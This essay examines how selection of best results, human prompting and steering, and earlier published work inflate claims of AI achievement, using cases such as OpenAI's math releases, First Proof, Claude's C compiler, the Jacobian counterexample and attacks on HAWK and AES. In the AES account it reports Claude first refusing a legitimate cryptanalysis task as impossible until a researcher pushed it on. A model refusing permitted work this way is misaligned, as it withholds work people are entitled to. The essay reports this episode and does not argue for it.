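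OpenAI said more about which problems it had tried when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. That problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few other important questions. When the agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems.

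People selected the Navier–Stokes problem partway through, based on what the model had already achieved. This is ordinary good management, and a program could perhaps make the same decision. But the model attempted all the problems, and Navier–Stokes used only about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens (the units of text that a model produces). A forecaster estimating how many tokens one such success takes should start from the full 300 billion.

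A developer cannot report only its best results when outsiders choose the problems, as in First Proof, and the developer publishes every attempt. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in the project's first batch and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five were probably correct, but experts found an error in another that OpenAI had been confident about.

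### The release of 6 October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 groups, each group presenting a result on one open problem. This time OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, so the success rate was about 9.3%.

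Human help during the runs seems to have been slight. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Prompts and summaries of the model's attempts are available for only ten results.

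In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Including failed attempts makes the figure about 11 times higher, or about 32 hours of thinking per success, if each failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one. It could be higher still, because a model may stop soon after it finds a proof but keep going when it doesn't.

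Of the 372 results, OpenAI counts 63% (about 234) as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases, according to Leech and colleagues. Counting only the full solutions lowers the success rate to about 6%.

About 156 of the results (42%) came with a complete Lean proof, meaning a program had certified the logic. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed as of 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems. That is a much smaller job than checking hundreds of proofs line by line. The other 216 or so depended on a less certain judgement that they were correct. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, together less than 5% of the release. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in mathematics at this level.

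The results also depend on one another. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. The proof relies on two other new results from the release, so an error in either could remove more than one item from the list. Four other papers cite the release's result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis.

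That zeta result was the most famous in the release. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one vertical line, with real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where these zeros could lie. The proof has a Lean version whose statement is only nine lines long, so a mismatch with the original problem is unlikely.

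OpenAI says that the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. The averages for the release therefore do not describe its best-known result. Someone who read that the model had made historic progress on the Riemann hypothesis, and that a typical result took three hours and one prompt, could easily conclude that the historic progress did too, which OpenAI never claimed.

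### Reading a success rate of 9%

A 9% success rate is high for open problems. Nobody was known to have solved them, and unlike school exam questions, they might not have had answers within reach. A mathematician given three hours to solve one chosen at random would almost always fail. For most of the history of AI, computers' success rate was practically zero.

The model also succeeded on problems that were neither easy nor obscure. Leech and colleagues count results in the release on 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI had tried all 500, that would be a rate of 18%, about twice the average for the whole set. Most of the 372 results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist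 at the University of Texas at Austin, expects no immediate practical use for any of the results. But he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many further things with them.

A mathematician with a similar open problem should have expected about a 9% chance of a publishable result and a 6% chance of a full solution, but someone who scrolls through 372 solved problems will tend to think the model solves most of what people give it. The list leaves out several thousand problems on which the model made no reported progress, and with them much of the information about its limits. If most of those problems came from a few fields, for example, the model might be close to useless in those fields and succeed far more than 9% of the time in others.

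It would also help to know how many more problems a second run would solve. If the failures were partly bad luck, the formula for repeated attempts implies that two independent runs per problem would raise the success rate from 9.3% to nearly 18%, but if the model cannot solve the remaining problems, a second run would add almost nothing. A single success rate is therefore not enough to tell whether more computing would produce many further results or very few.

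A success rate also depends on who compiled the list of problems. Leech and colleagues compare the October figure of 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, or OpenAI may have counted partial results differently, so the drop does not imply that the model got worse or that the earlier figure was false. To compare models over time, forecasters need the same problems and the same rules for success, as in a set of 68 open problems that Epoch AI compiled in 2026.

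### Private tests on leaderboards

Selection can inflate test scores as well as lists of discoveries. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and its rankings have been a popular measure of progress. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 analysis of the site, found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and then publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before launching Llama 4, then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

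The best of many scores is usually too high, even if every vote is honest. Each score contains some random error, because it depends on which people happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and the typical error is 10 rating points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true value, because it belongs to the luckiest variant. In practice some variants are better, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. A new round of votes on the winner alone would show how much.

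People select twice here, first when visitors vote and again when the company decides which score to keep. The bias also grows with the number of variants tested, but each added variant increases it by less. If companies test more variants before each launch, the top scores can rise from year to year without any improvement in the models, and a forecaster who extrapolates from those scores will project future progress from gains that came partly from the extra testing.

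## Prompting, steering and editing by people

Besides choosing among a system's finished results, people can improve the results themselves. They can put part of the idea into the prompt, build a harness or tests to guide the work, steer the system while it runs, or edit what it produces.

The replacement test asks whether a non-expert or a fixed script could have supplied the same help. If so, the system could manage without an expert next time, and the help should barely affect a forecast. If not, the result is evidence of what the system and that expert can do together. Each kind of help needs its own version of the test:

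| Kind of help | Example | Replacement to try |
|---|---|---|
| Expert prompt | A hint about which method will work | A prompt that a non-expert writes from the published statement of the problem |
| Harness or tests | Software that finds the model's errors | The same software, unchanged, on a different problem |
| Steering | "Go back to your second approach" | Messages that someone wrote before the run began |
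| Repair or editing | Closing a gap in a proof | A second model, or an editor who doesn't know the subject |

Help can pass this test and still be necessary. For example, a model might stop before finishing a task unless someone types "keep going", but a three-line program could send that message instead.

The best evidence comes from rerunning the task with the replacement, preferably several times. If a system succeeds in 30% of runs with an expert's help, and the expert makes no difference, three runs without the expert would still all fail about a third of the time. Developers rarely publish such reruns, so outsiders usually have to judge from whatever record exists of what people did.

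### An essay and a short film

In September 2020 the Guardian published an essay credited to OpenAI's GPT-3 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" According to the newspaper's note on the essay, its staff wrote the instructions and an opening paragraph, and a student, Liam Porr, fed them to the model. GPT-3 produced eight essays. The editors took the best parts of each, cut lines and paragraphs, and rearranged some of the rest. They said they could have printed any one of the eight whole, and that the editing took less time than it does for many human opinion pieces.

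That comparison leaves out that the editors had eight drafts to work from, where a columnist normally sends in one. The drafts came to about 4,000 words if each ran to the 500 that the instructions requested. The published essay was good evidence of the sentences GPT-3 could write but much weaker evidence that it could sustain an argument, because the editors chose which passages to keep and where to put them. No software could do that job well in 2020, so the editing fails the replacement test for its time. Readers would have learned more from one of the eight drafts, chosen at random. The newspaper disclosed its method, and only the word "entire" in the headline was really misleading.

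People did more of the work on *Air Head*, a film of under a minute and a half about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. OpenAI released it in March 2024 to show what artists could do with Sora, its video generator. Shy Kids, the Toronto group that made it, described the process a few weeks later in an interview with the visual-effects site fxguide. Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production, guessed that the group had generated about 300 times as much footage as it used, which would be more than six hours of video.

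Sora could not reliably keep the character consistent between clips. The balloon sometimes came out in the wrong colour or with a face on it. The group corrected these errors by hand with ordinary effects software, adjusted the speed and colour of clips, sharpened them, and added a human voice-over. A non-expert could have thrown away the clips with a red balloon, but could not have cut the rest into a story or painted out the errors convincingly. *Air Head* showed that Sora could produce striking shots a few seconds long. A forecaster who took it as evidence that software could make a short film from a description would have credited Sora with work done by a small production company.

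In both cases the audience could not compare the published work with the raw material. Mathematicians can easily allow this comparison by publishing the model's original outputs. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* reports that no mathematician supplied the next lemma for its five main proofs, and that its authors fixed some minor mistakes while editing. The original outputs are on the project's website, so outsiders can see how large the repairs were and specialists can check whether the mistakes were minor. Even a small repair, though, may need an expert to notice the mistake.

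### Steering in the first First Proof round

Eleven mathematicians set up First Proof to test what AI could do with research problems without human help. Their rules barred human mathematical input or prodding, Scientific American reported. In their own tests, the organisers gave each problem to a model once, with no further conversation. Models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026).

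OpenAI's submission came from a week of staff working with a model that was still in training. OpenAI describes the human supervision as limited and lists what it involved. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After experts read some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. Staff also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts.

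A script could easily have handled the exchange with ChatGPT. The suggestions to retry a strategy are harder to judge. The model came up with the strategies, but somebody had to recognise which failed attempt was worth another try. People who know a field are better at this, and James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, says that two of the problems the model solved came from fields familiar to many of the team. Requests for clarification can lead to corrections as well as better wording, because a model asked to expand a weak step may find that the step is wrong and fix it. An expert who points to that step has helped find the error.

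Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, at first considered at least six of the ten solutions probably correct. Experts then found an error in the solution to problem 2, which reduced the number to five, with several others still to be reviewed.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement from two to five came from the help. OpenAI's model may have been better than those the organisers tested, and it had more than one try. It also changed during the week. Lee says it could solve problems 9 and 10 at the start, and at least three more as its training went on. He credits the training, which is plausible, but staff were also making suggestions and collecting expert feedback meanwhile. Separating these causes would require giving the final model all ten problems with no help.

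The records are too poor to settle the question in any other way. The researchers did not keep clear transcripts, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. OpenAI later added an appendix of prompts and examples, but these were meant to simulate what its staff had typed, not record it. Pachocki said that the method "leaves a lot to be desired".

OpenAI tried something close to a replacement test. When it updated its report, its researchers said they had developed a prompting technique that would produce similar results without human intervention, but The Stack reports that they had tried it on only one of the proofs. This is some evidence that the technique could have replaced the staff on that problem, though it is weakened because the researchers developed the technique after learning which kinds of prompting had worked. The organisers had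 also released their solutions on 13 February, so a later run would be a fair test only if the model could not look them up.

### The tests behind Claude's C compiler

A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions a processor can carry out. In February 2026, sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one in two weeks, at a computing cost of just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor. The full title of Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* ends with "With Zero Human Input". InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) qualifies that claim with its last word.

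Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, provided the human input. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, his account of the project, he says he put most of his effort into the tests, the feedback and the rest of the environment around the agents. He left the agents to write the compiler and decide what to work on next.

Part of this harness passes the replacement test easily. A loop of a few lines restarted Claude whenever it finished a task, and agents claimed tasks by writing small text files to avoid duplicating work. Anyone could reuse this on another project. Carlini also collected existing compiler test suites, which took people years to write but are available to anyone.

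He built other parts after watching the agents fail. When the agents began breaking old features each time they added a new one, he set up stricter checks to stop them. The most important change came when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then each agent could pick a different failing test, but building the kernel is one enormous task, so all sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's work.

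Carlini's solution was a new test that used GCC, a long-established C compiler, as a reference. It built most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were not the source of the problem. If it failed, the test could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Each agent could then work on a different bug in different files.

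This help fails the replacement test because Carlini could not have written his test before the project began without foreseeing the problem, and a non-expert would probably not have thought of it. The project also provides unusually direct evidence that the help mattered, since sixteen agents working in parallel were stuck before he made the change and made progress afterwards. They might eventually have solved the problem without him.

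It would still be wrong to credit Carlini with the compiler. He had given the same project to earlier Claude 4 models. The first ones could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project. Every model had the benefit of his skill, so it cannot explain most of the difference in their results, although his harness may have improved along the way. He also tried hard to fix several of the compiler's remaining faults and did not fully succeed. The compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because Claude's code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The code it produced also ran more slowly than GCC's did with all optimisations turned off.

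Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, highlights Lattner's point that AI is automating implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. The division of labour in this project fits that description. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that models could write large programs when someone supplied a nearly perfect way to check them. This is easier to supply for a compiler than for most software because good compilers already exist to compare it with.

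### The Jacobian counterexample

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about maps that use only polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never crushes or folds space locally. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map can then undo it.

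Alpöge's map takes three numbers (x, y, z) to three others, and its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so it has no inverse. The third output, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, is easy to check by hand. It is 0 at all three points. At the second, for example, it is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

It is much harder to establish how Alpöge and Claude found the map. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which checked the result by computer, reports that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Alpöge did not answer Roytburg's questions for *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (2026). Nearly two months later, Arno van den Essen,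 who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, still found it "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at the example. By then Anthropic had written, in a post about another result, that Claude Fable 5 "resolved" the conjecture.

Mathew's suggestion passes the replacement test, because the conjecture was famous and appears on published lists of important problems. Even the advice to look for a counterexample in three or more dimensions was in the literature, since van den Essen had suggested in 1997 that the conjecture might be true in two dimensions and false in general.

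A hint about where to look would be a larger contribution, because blind search would almost certainly have failed, as Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The counterexample map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, and 1,329 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 for all three components of the map. Finding the counterexample therefore required finding a special form in which the cancellations happen together.

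Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, shows how little work is left once one knows that form. A component of an invertible map can never be a product of simpler polynomials. He therefore begins with a component that is one, x + x²y + x³z = x(1 + xy + x²z), and looks for two others that would make the determinant constant. He takes the simplest option at each step:

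1. He assumes the other two components have the forms a + bz and c + dz, where a, b, c and d are polynomials in x and y. The determinant then contains no power of z above z².
2. Making the z² term vanish leads him to b = u³ and d = xu², where u is another polynomial in x and y.
3. Making the z term vanish leads him to u = 1 + λxy, where λ is a number, and to simple expressions for a and c in terms of y and u.
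4. Requiring the rest of the determinant to be constant gives λ = −2/3.

The result is Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled. The derivation takes a few pages of algebra, but van den Essen had already seen the answer. He started from a former student's remark, made in a conversation about Alpöge's map, that its third component is a product. He also admits that he first thought it too much to hope that a simpler polynomial of the same kind, x + x²y, could be part of a three-dimensional counterexample, though it turned out that it could.

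So one sentence in a prompt could have greatly changed how much Claude had to work out for itself. If Alpöge told it to try a component that factors and to keep the others linear in z, the remaining calculation was one that a good student could finish. If he wrote only "find a counterexample", Claude found an idea that specialists had missed for decades. The published record is consistent with either prompt and with anything in between. His announcement credits Claude, which suggests that the model played a large role, but he works for the company that sells it. A transcript would show how much guidance he gave.

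### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message is authentic. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a US government competition for new standards. Experts had reviewed it for two years when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a much better way to attack it.

HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could break the method faster, but they had not established whether anyone could find one. Mythos found one, which reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions that people would use remain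 impractical to break, but HAWK's designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the human role in more detail than most announcements do. One researcher worked with the model in a harness that let several agents collaborate, run mathematical software and read published papers. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. According to Anthropic, the researcher only managed the project, for example by advising the agents how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. The process took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

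The key idea came from an exchange between two agents. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and they eventually agreed on the attack. Here another copy of the model sent the agent back to a promising approach, which people had sometimes done during OpenAI's First Proof week.

By Anthropic's account, the help passes most of the replacement test, because someone without specialist knowledge supplied it and advice on keeping notes could go into the harness for every future run. But a person with no background in computer science might not have managed as well, since choosing a suitable library takes some knowledge. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* calls the HAWK work semi-autonomous, but says a second attack, on a weakened form of the AES cipher, was fully autonomous once a researcher had built the harness.

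Anthropic's post prints verbatim prompts only for the AES attack, so readers can easily assume they describe the HAWK attack too. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, discusses the two attacks together and cites the prompts as evidence that no team of specialists had carefully tuned the model. That may also be true of HAWK, but the evidence for that is Anthropic's summary of what the researcher typed. Anyone can check the HAWK attack itself by running Anthropic's published code against a weakened version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovers the key.

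The AES prompts were crude. Claude at first refused to try, saying that nobody could improve on existing attacks against such a well-studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to think the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting, and Claude rewrote its own harness to search for new ideas. The researcher then suggested attacking seven of the cipher's ten rounds instead of six. Over the next three days, Claude received three substantive messages, which all told it to keep looking for something difficult and worth publishing and could have been sent by a script. The suggestion to attack seven rounds contained slightly more information, but Claude could have got it from a list of the best published attacks.

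People did far more work after the AES run than during it. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, and Anthropic counts several hundred hours of learning the necessary cryptography, validating the claim and preparing the paper. The need for such checking limits how quickly a company could use a model that produces ideas like this every week, even though the ideas are still the model's own.

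### Generic help and how soon software replaces it

People who think human help matters little for forecasts argue that most of it is generic and software soon takes it over. A result from August 2026 supports them better than any of the cases above. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. The previous lower bound was 41.6%.

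Anthropic says that Sumner's messages during this time were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". It thinks they helped the model overcome its doubts, so they may well have been necessary, but they contained no mathematics. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* repeats this description, citing the company's post, so it isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic has published detailed transcripts, which anyone can check for mathematical hints.

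The HAWK and AES attacks and the history of First Proof support the same conclusion, although the HAWK attack is less well documented. Davide Castelvecchi reported in *Nature* that the best system in First Proof's second round, whose rules allowed no interaction during a run, solved six of ten new problems. That is one more than OpenAI still defended after a week of steering its model in February, though the problems were different and may have been easier or harder.

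Within about three years, chatbots could write a passable opinion piece in one go, so the Guardian editors' special role was no longer needed. Software has replaced only part of the human work on *Air Head*. Sora 2, which OpenAI released in September 2025, generates speech and sound along with the picture and can put the same person into different clips, but someone still has to decide what the film is about and which shots to include.

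Carlini's compiler supports only half of the argument. His loop was generic, and the AES run suggests that models can now improve a harness when told to. But his comparison with GCC was a response to one specific failure. A newer model might come up with the same idea, and someone could easily test this by giving it only the original goal and the standard test suites. Until someone does, a forecaster should not assume that the next model can do without the expert's help just because it is better.

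Choosing the question may take longer to automate. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg in July that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that their questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. Claude's zeta result, only weeks later, is a partial counterexample, because Sumner had asked for something else and the model found a related question it could answer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, took it as further evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve the specific problems people give it.

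The Jacobian counterexample cannot support either side while the prompts remain unpublished. Many people cite it as proof that a model can find what specialists missed, and the later results make that reading more believable than it was in July. But those results came from other models under other conditions, so they don't show what Alpöge typed.

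## Earlier human work presented as machine discovery

Even when nobody helps a model during a run, its result can depend heavily on human work if people had already published most of the answer. Building on published work is ordinary scholarship as long as authors cite it and claim only what they added. A milestone becomes misleading when readers credit the machine with steps that people had already taken.

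The 2026 Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics asks authors to keep to existing norms of attribution, but how fairly a proof credits earlier work doesn't determine how much new mathematics it contains. To judge a model's capability, a forecaster mainly needs to know how much work was left when the model started.

### From retrieval to a new idea

A machine's contribution to a result falls roughly into one of four levels: retrieving a full solution, adapting a nearly complete one, combining known techniques, or introducing a new idea.

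In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, including number 397. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that this problem had already appeared in the 2012 contest to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model may have retrieved a solution from its training data or worked one out itself, and the proof could look the same in both cases. Either way, the proof is little evidence of research ability, because the question was written for secondary-school students.

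A good example of adaptation is an experiment with gradient descent, a method that finds the lowest point of a curve by taking repeated steps downhill. A 2025 paper examined how large the steps can be without any step bringing more improvement than the one before. Its first version proved that steps of up to 1/L always work, where L measures how sharply the slope can change, and that steps above 1.75/L sometimes fail. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave GPT-5 Pro that version and asked it to improve the condition on step size. In about 18 minutes, the model proved that steps of up to 1.5/L work, which closed two-thirds of the gap between 1/L and 1.75/L.

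The paper's second version had already closed the whole gap. But the model's proof differed from the human proof in that version, and Bubeck reports in a chapter of Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, that he found no web search in the model's reasoning. He describes its proof as a variant of the argument in the first version, and thinks most experts would have needed a few days to find it.

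Erdős Problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others, belongs one level higher. GPT-5.2 Pro solved it in January 2026, and nobody has found an earlier proof. But Liu calls the problem minor and says known methods were enough to solve it.

A model introduces a new idea when it applies a concept or connection that specialists had not managed to use on the problem. Most new ideas in mathematics build on old ones, so the distinction between a new idea and a combination of existing ones is unclear. One practical sign of a new idea is that other people start using it to solve different problems.

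### The Erdős claims of October 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Two mathematicians had used the model to search for papers about problems that Thomas Bloom's database listed as open, and it had located published solutions to ten of them, so Weil was wrong to call those problems previously unsolved.

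Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally knew of no paper solving the problem. Bubeck, who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that the model had only found solutions that were already in the literature. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, according to stephenvantran.pages.dev (2026).

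OpenAI gave a more careful account a month later in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, whose co-authors include Bubeck and Weil. The paper puts this search in a chapter on "deep literature search" and describes separate work on Erdős problems under new results. The literature chapter also contains what Bubeck and colleagues call a cautionary tale, in which GPT-5 produced a proof about a type of code with no mention that a mathematician had already published the argument.

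The search itself was useful. Erdős wrote more than 1,000 papers, and an answer to one of his questions may be a side remark in an article on something else, in another language or in the vocabulary of another field. A keyword search easily misses such remarks. Bubeck and colleagues say that GPT-5 can look for the underlying concept instead of the words, and a mathematician can check its answer by reading the paper it names, which is much quicker than checking a new proof. For someone who needs the theorem, a forgotten proof from 1961 is as good as a new one, and finding it can save months of duplicated work.

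Bloom built the site partly hoping to clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In the 20 months before September 2025, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, and some of those had been solved years earlier. So a forecaster could reasonably have concluded from the October search that AI would soon speed up the work of finding relevant papers, but it was a mistake to treat the search results as ten new proofs.

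### How contamination distorts a success rate

Contamination means that a solution, or most of one, is already in a model's training data or in literature the model can search. It is most misleading when the model rarely solves anything new.

Suppose a list contains 1,000 problems marked "open", and 50 of them have forgotten solutions. A model recovers 40 of the 50. If it can also solve 1% of the other 950, it adds about ten new solutions, so about 80% of its apparent discoveries are old. If a later model recovers the same 40 but can solve 20% of the other 950, it adds 190 new solutions, and about 17% of its apparent discoveries are old. The same list is therefore much more misleading about the weaker model than about the stronger one.

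Real results from early 2026 resembled the weaker model's. The Google researchers originally counted eight of their 13 Erdős results as already solved in older papers. Quanta Magazine counts nine old solutions and four new ones, which suggests that one more apparent discovery had a predecessor.

Careful people also missed old solutions. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333 that he and a friend, Liam Price, had obtained from a model. He believed it was the first time a language model had resolved an open Erdős problem fully autonomously. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

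Forgotten solutions are mostly a danger with obscure problems. Hundreds of specialists have read the literature around a famous conjecture, so one of them would almost certainly have found a complete published proof. But a famous problem attracts many partial solutions, and some of those could still be overlooked.

The cleanest way to rule out retrieval is to use questions whose answers nobody has published, as First Proof does. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague asked other physicists for such questions, each hard enough to take a top researcher about a day. In September 2026 leading models could solve about 60% of them. By the time the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Whether or not retrieval of finished answers explains the October 2025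 claims, it cannot explain most of what models could do a year later. The models could still have learned all the necessary techniques from published work.

### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

In 1954 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists use approximations of it with great success, but nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Proving it is half of a Millennium Prize problem, which Jaffe and Witten describe in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

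On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence half. The proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson's *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* (2026). OpenAI gave it to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The committee included Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the problem. It accepted the result in November.

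A standard way to build such a theory has three steps:

1. Replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, on which the theory is easy to define.
2. Make the grid finer and show that the important quantities stay bounded instead of growing to infinity. This property is called ultraviolet stability.
3. Show that the theory's predictions settle down to a limit as the spacing shrinks to zero, and that the limit is a quantum theory of the right kind.

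OpenAI's models relied on earlier human work for a good part of the second step. In a series of papers in the 1980s, the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban made progress towards proving ultraviolet stability in four dimensions. OpenAI's construction builds in part on that work, according to *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), a paper on a simpler relative of the theory.

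The third step was still missing. Work in this tradition produces a coarse version of the theory by averaging over the fine details of the grid. According to the same paper, it isn't clear how measurable quantities in the coarse version relate to those in the continuous theory, even in two dimensions, where mathematicians already know that a good continuous theory exists. The construction of the full limit in four dimensions is new, as nobody had published one in the 37 years after Balaban's last paper in the series.

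*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes two faults that the committee found. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. Committee members wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. They also concluded that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". Their statement doesn't list the missing credits, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the proof comes from earlier work.

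On the scale, the result falls between adapting a nearly complete solution and combining known techniques, probably nearer the second, since a large step was missing and experts had not supplied it for decades. But the problem was less difficult than the long wait suggests. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog, explains that few people worked on it because they considered it too hard and not urgent, and a young researcher could not build a career on it. Career concerns don't keep a machine from working on such a problem. The models still had to master a difficult body of work and complete it, which is a much greater feat than finding a forgotten paper.

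People have laid less groundwork for the mass gap, the second half of the prize problem, than for the existence proof. Mathematicians have proved a mass gap for a simpler theory on a three-dimensional grid. For the four-dimensional theories in the prize problem, no one has proved it for forces of every strength, even on a grid. Anyone who expects the second half to follow quickly because the first has been solved should allow for that difference. If a model proves the mass gap soon anyway, that will be stronger evidence of originality than the existence proof.

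### Help from unpublished work

A model could also draw on unpublished work, leaving outsiders no paper to compare with its proof. This possibility became a concern when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem for about a year with Levent Alpöge, using several AI systems, including OpenAI's Codex. They built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa into how an external force can make a fluid's motion break down. OpenAI's proof also uses an external force.

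Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. According to Smithsonian magazine, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data but did not answer the question about training. He accuses nobody and says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before OpenAI had its own result. Liu mentions a similar concern among researchers that key ideas in OpenAI's ten August results may have come from their unpublished work. None of this establishes that any model copied anything.

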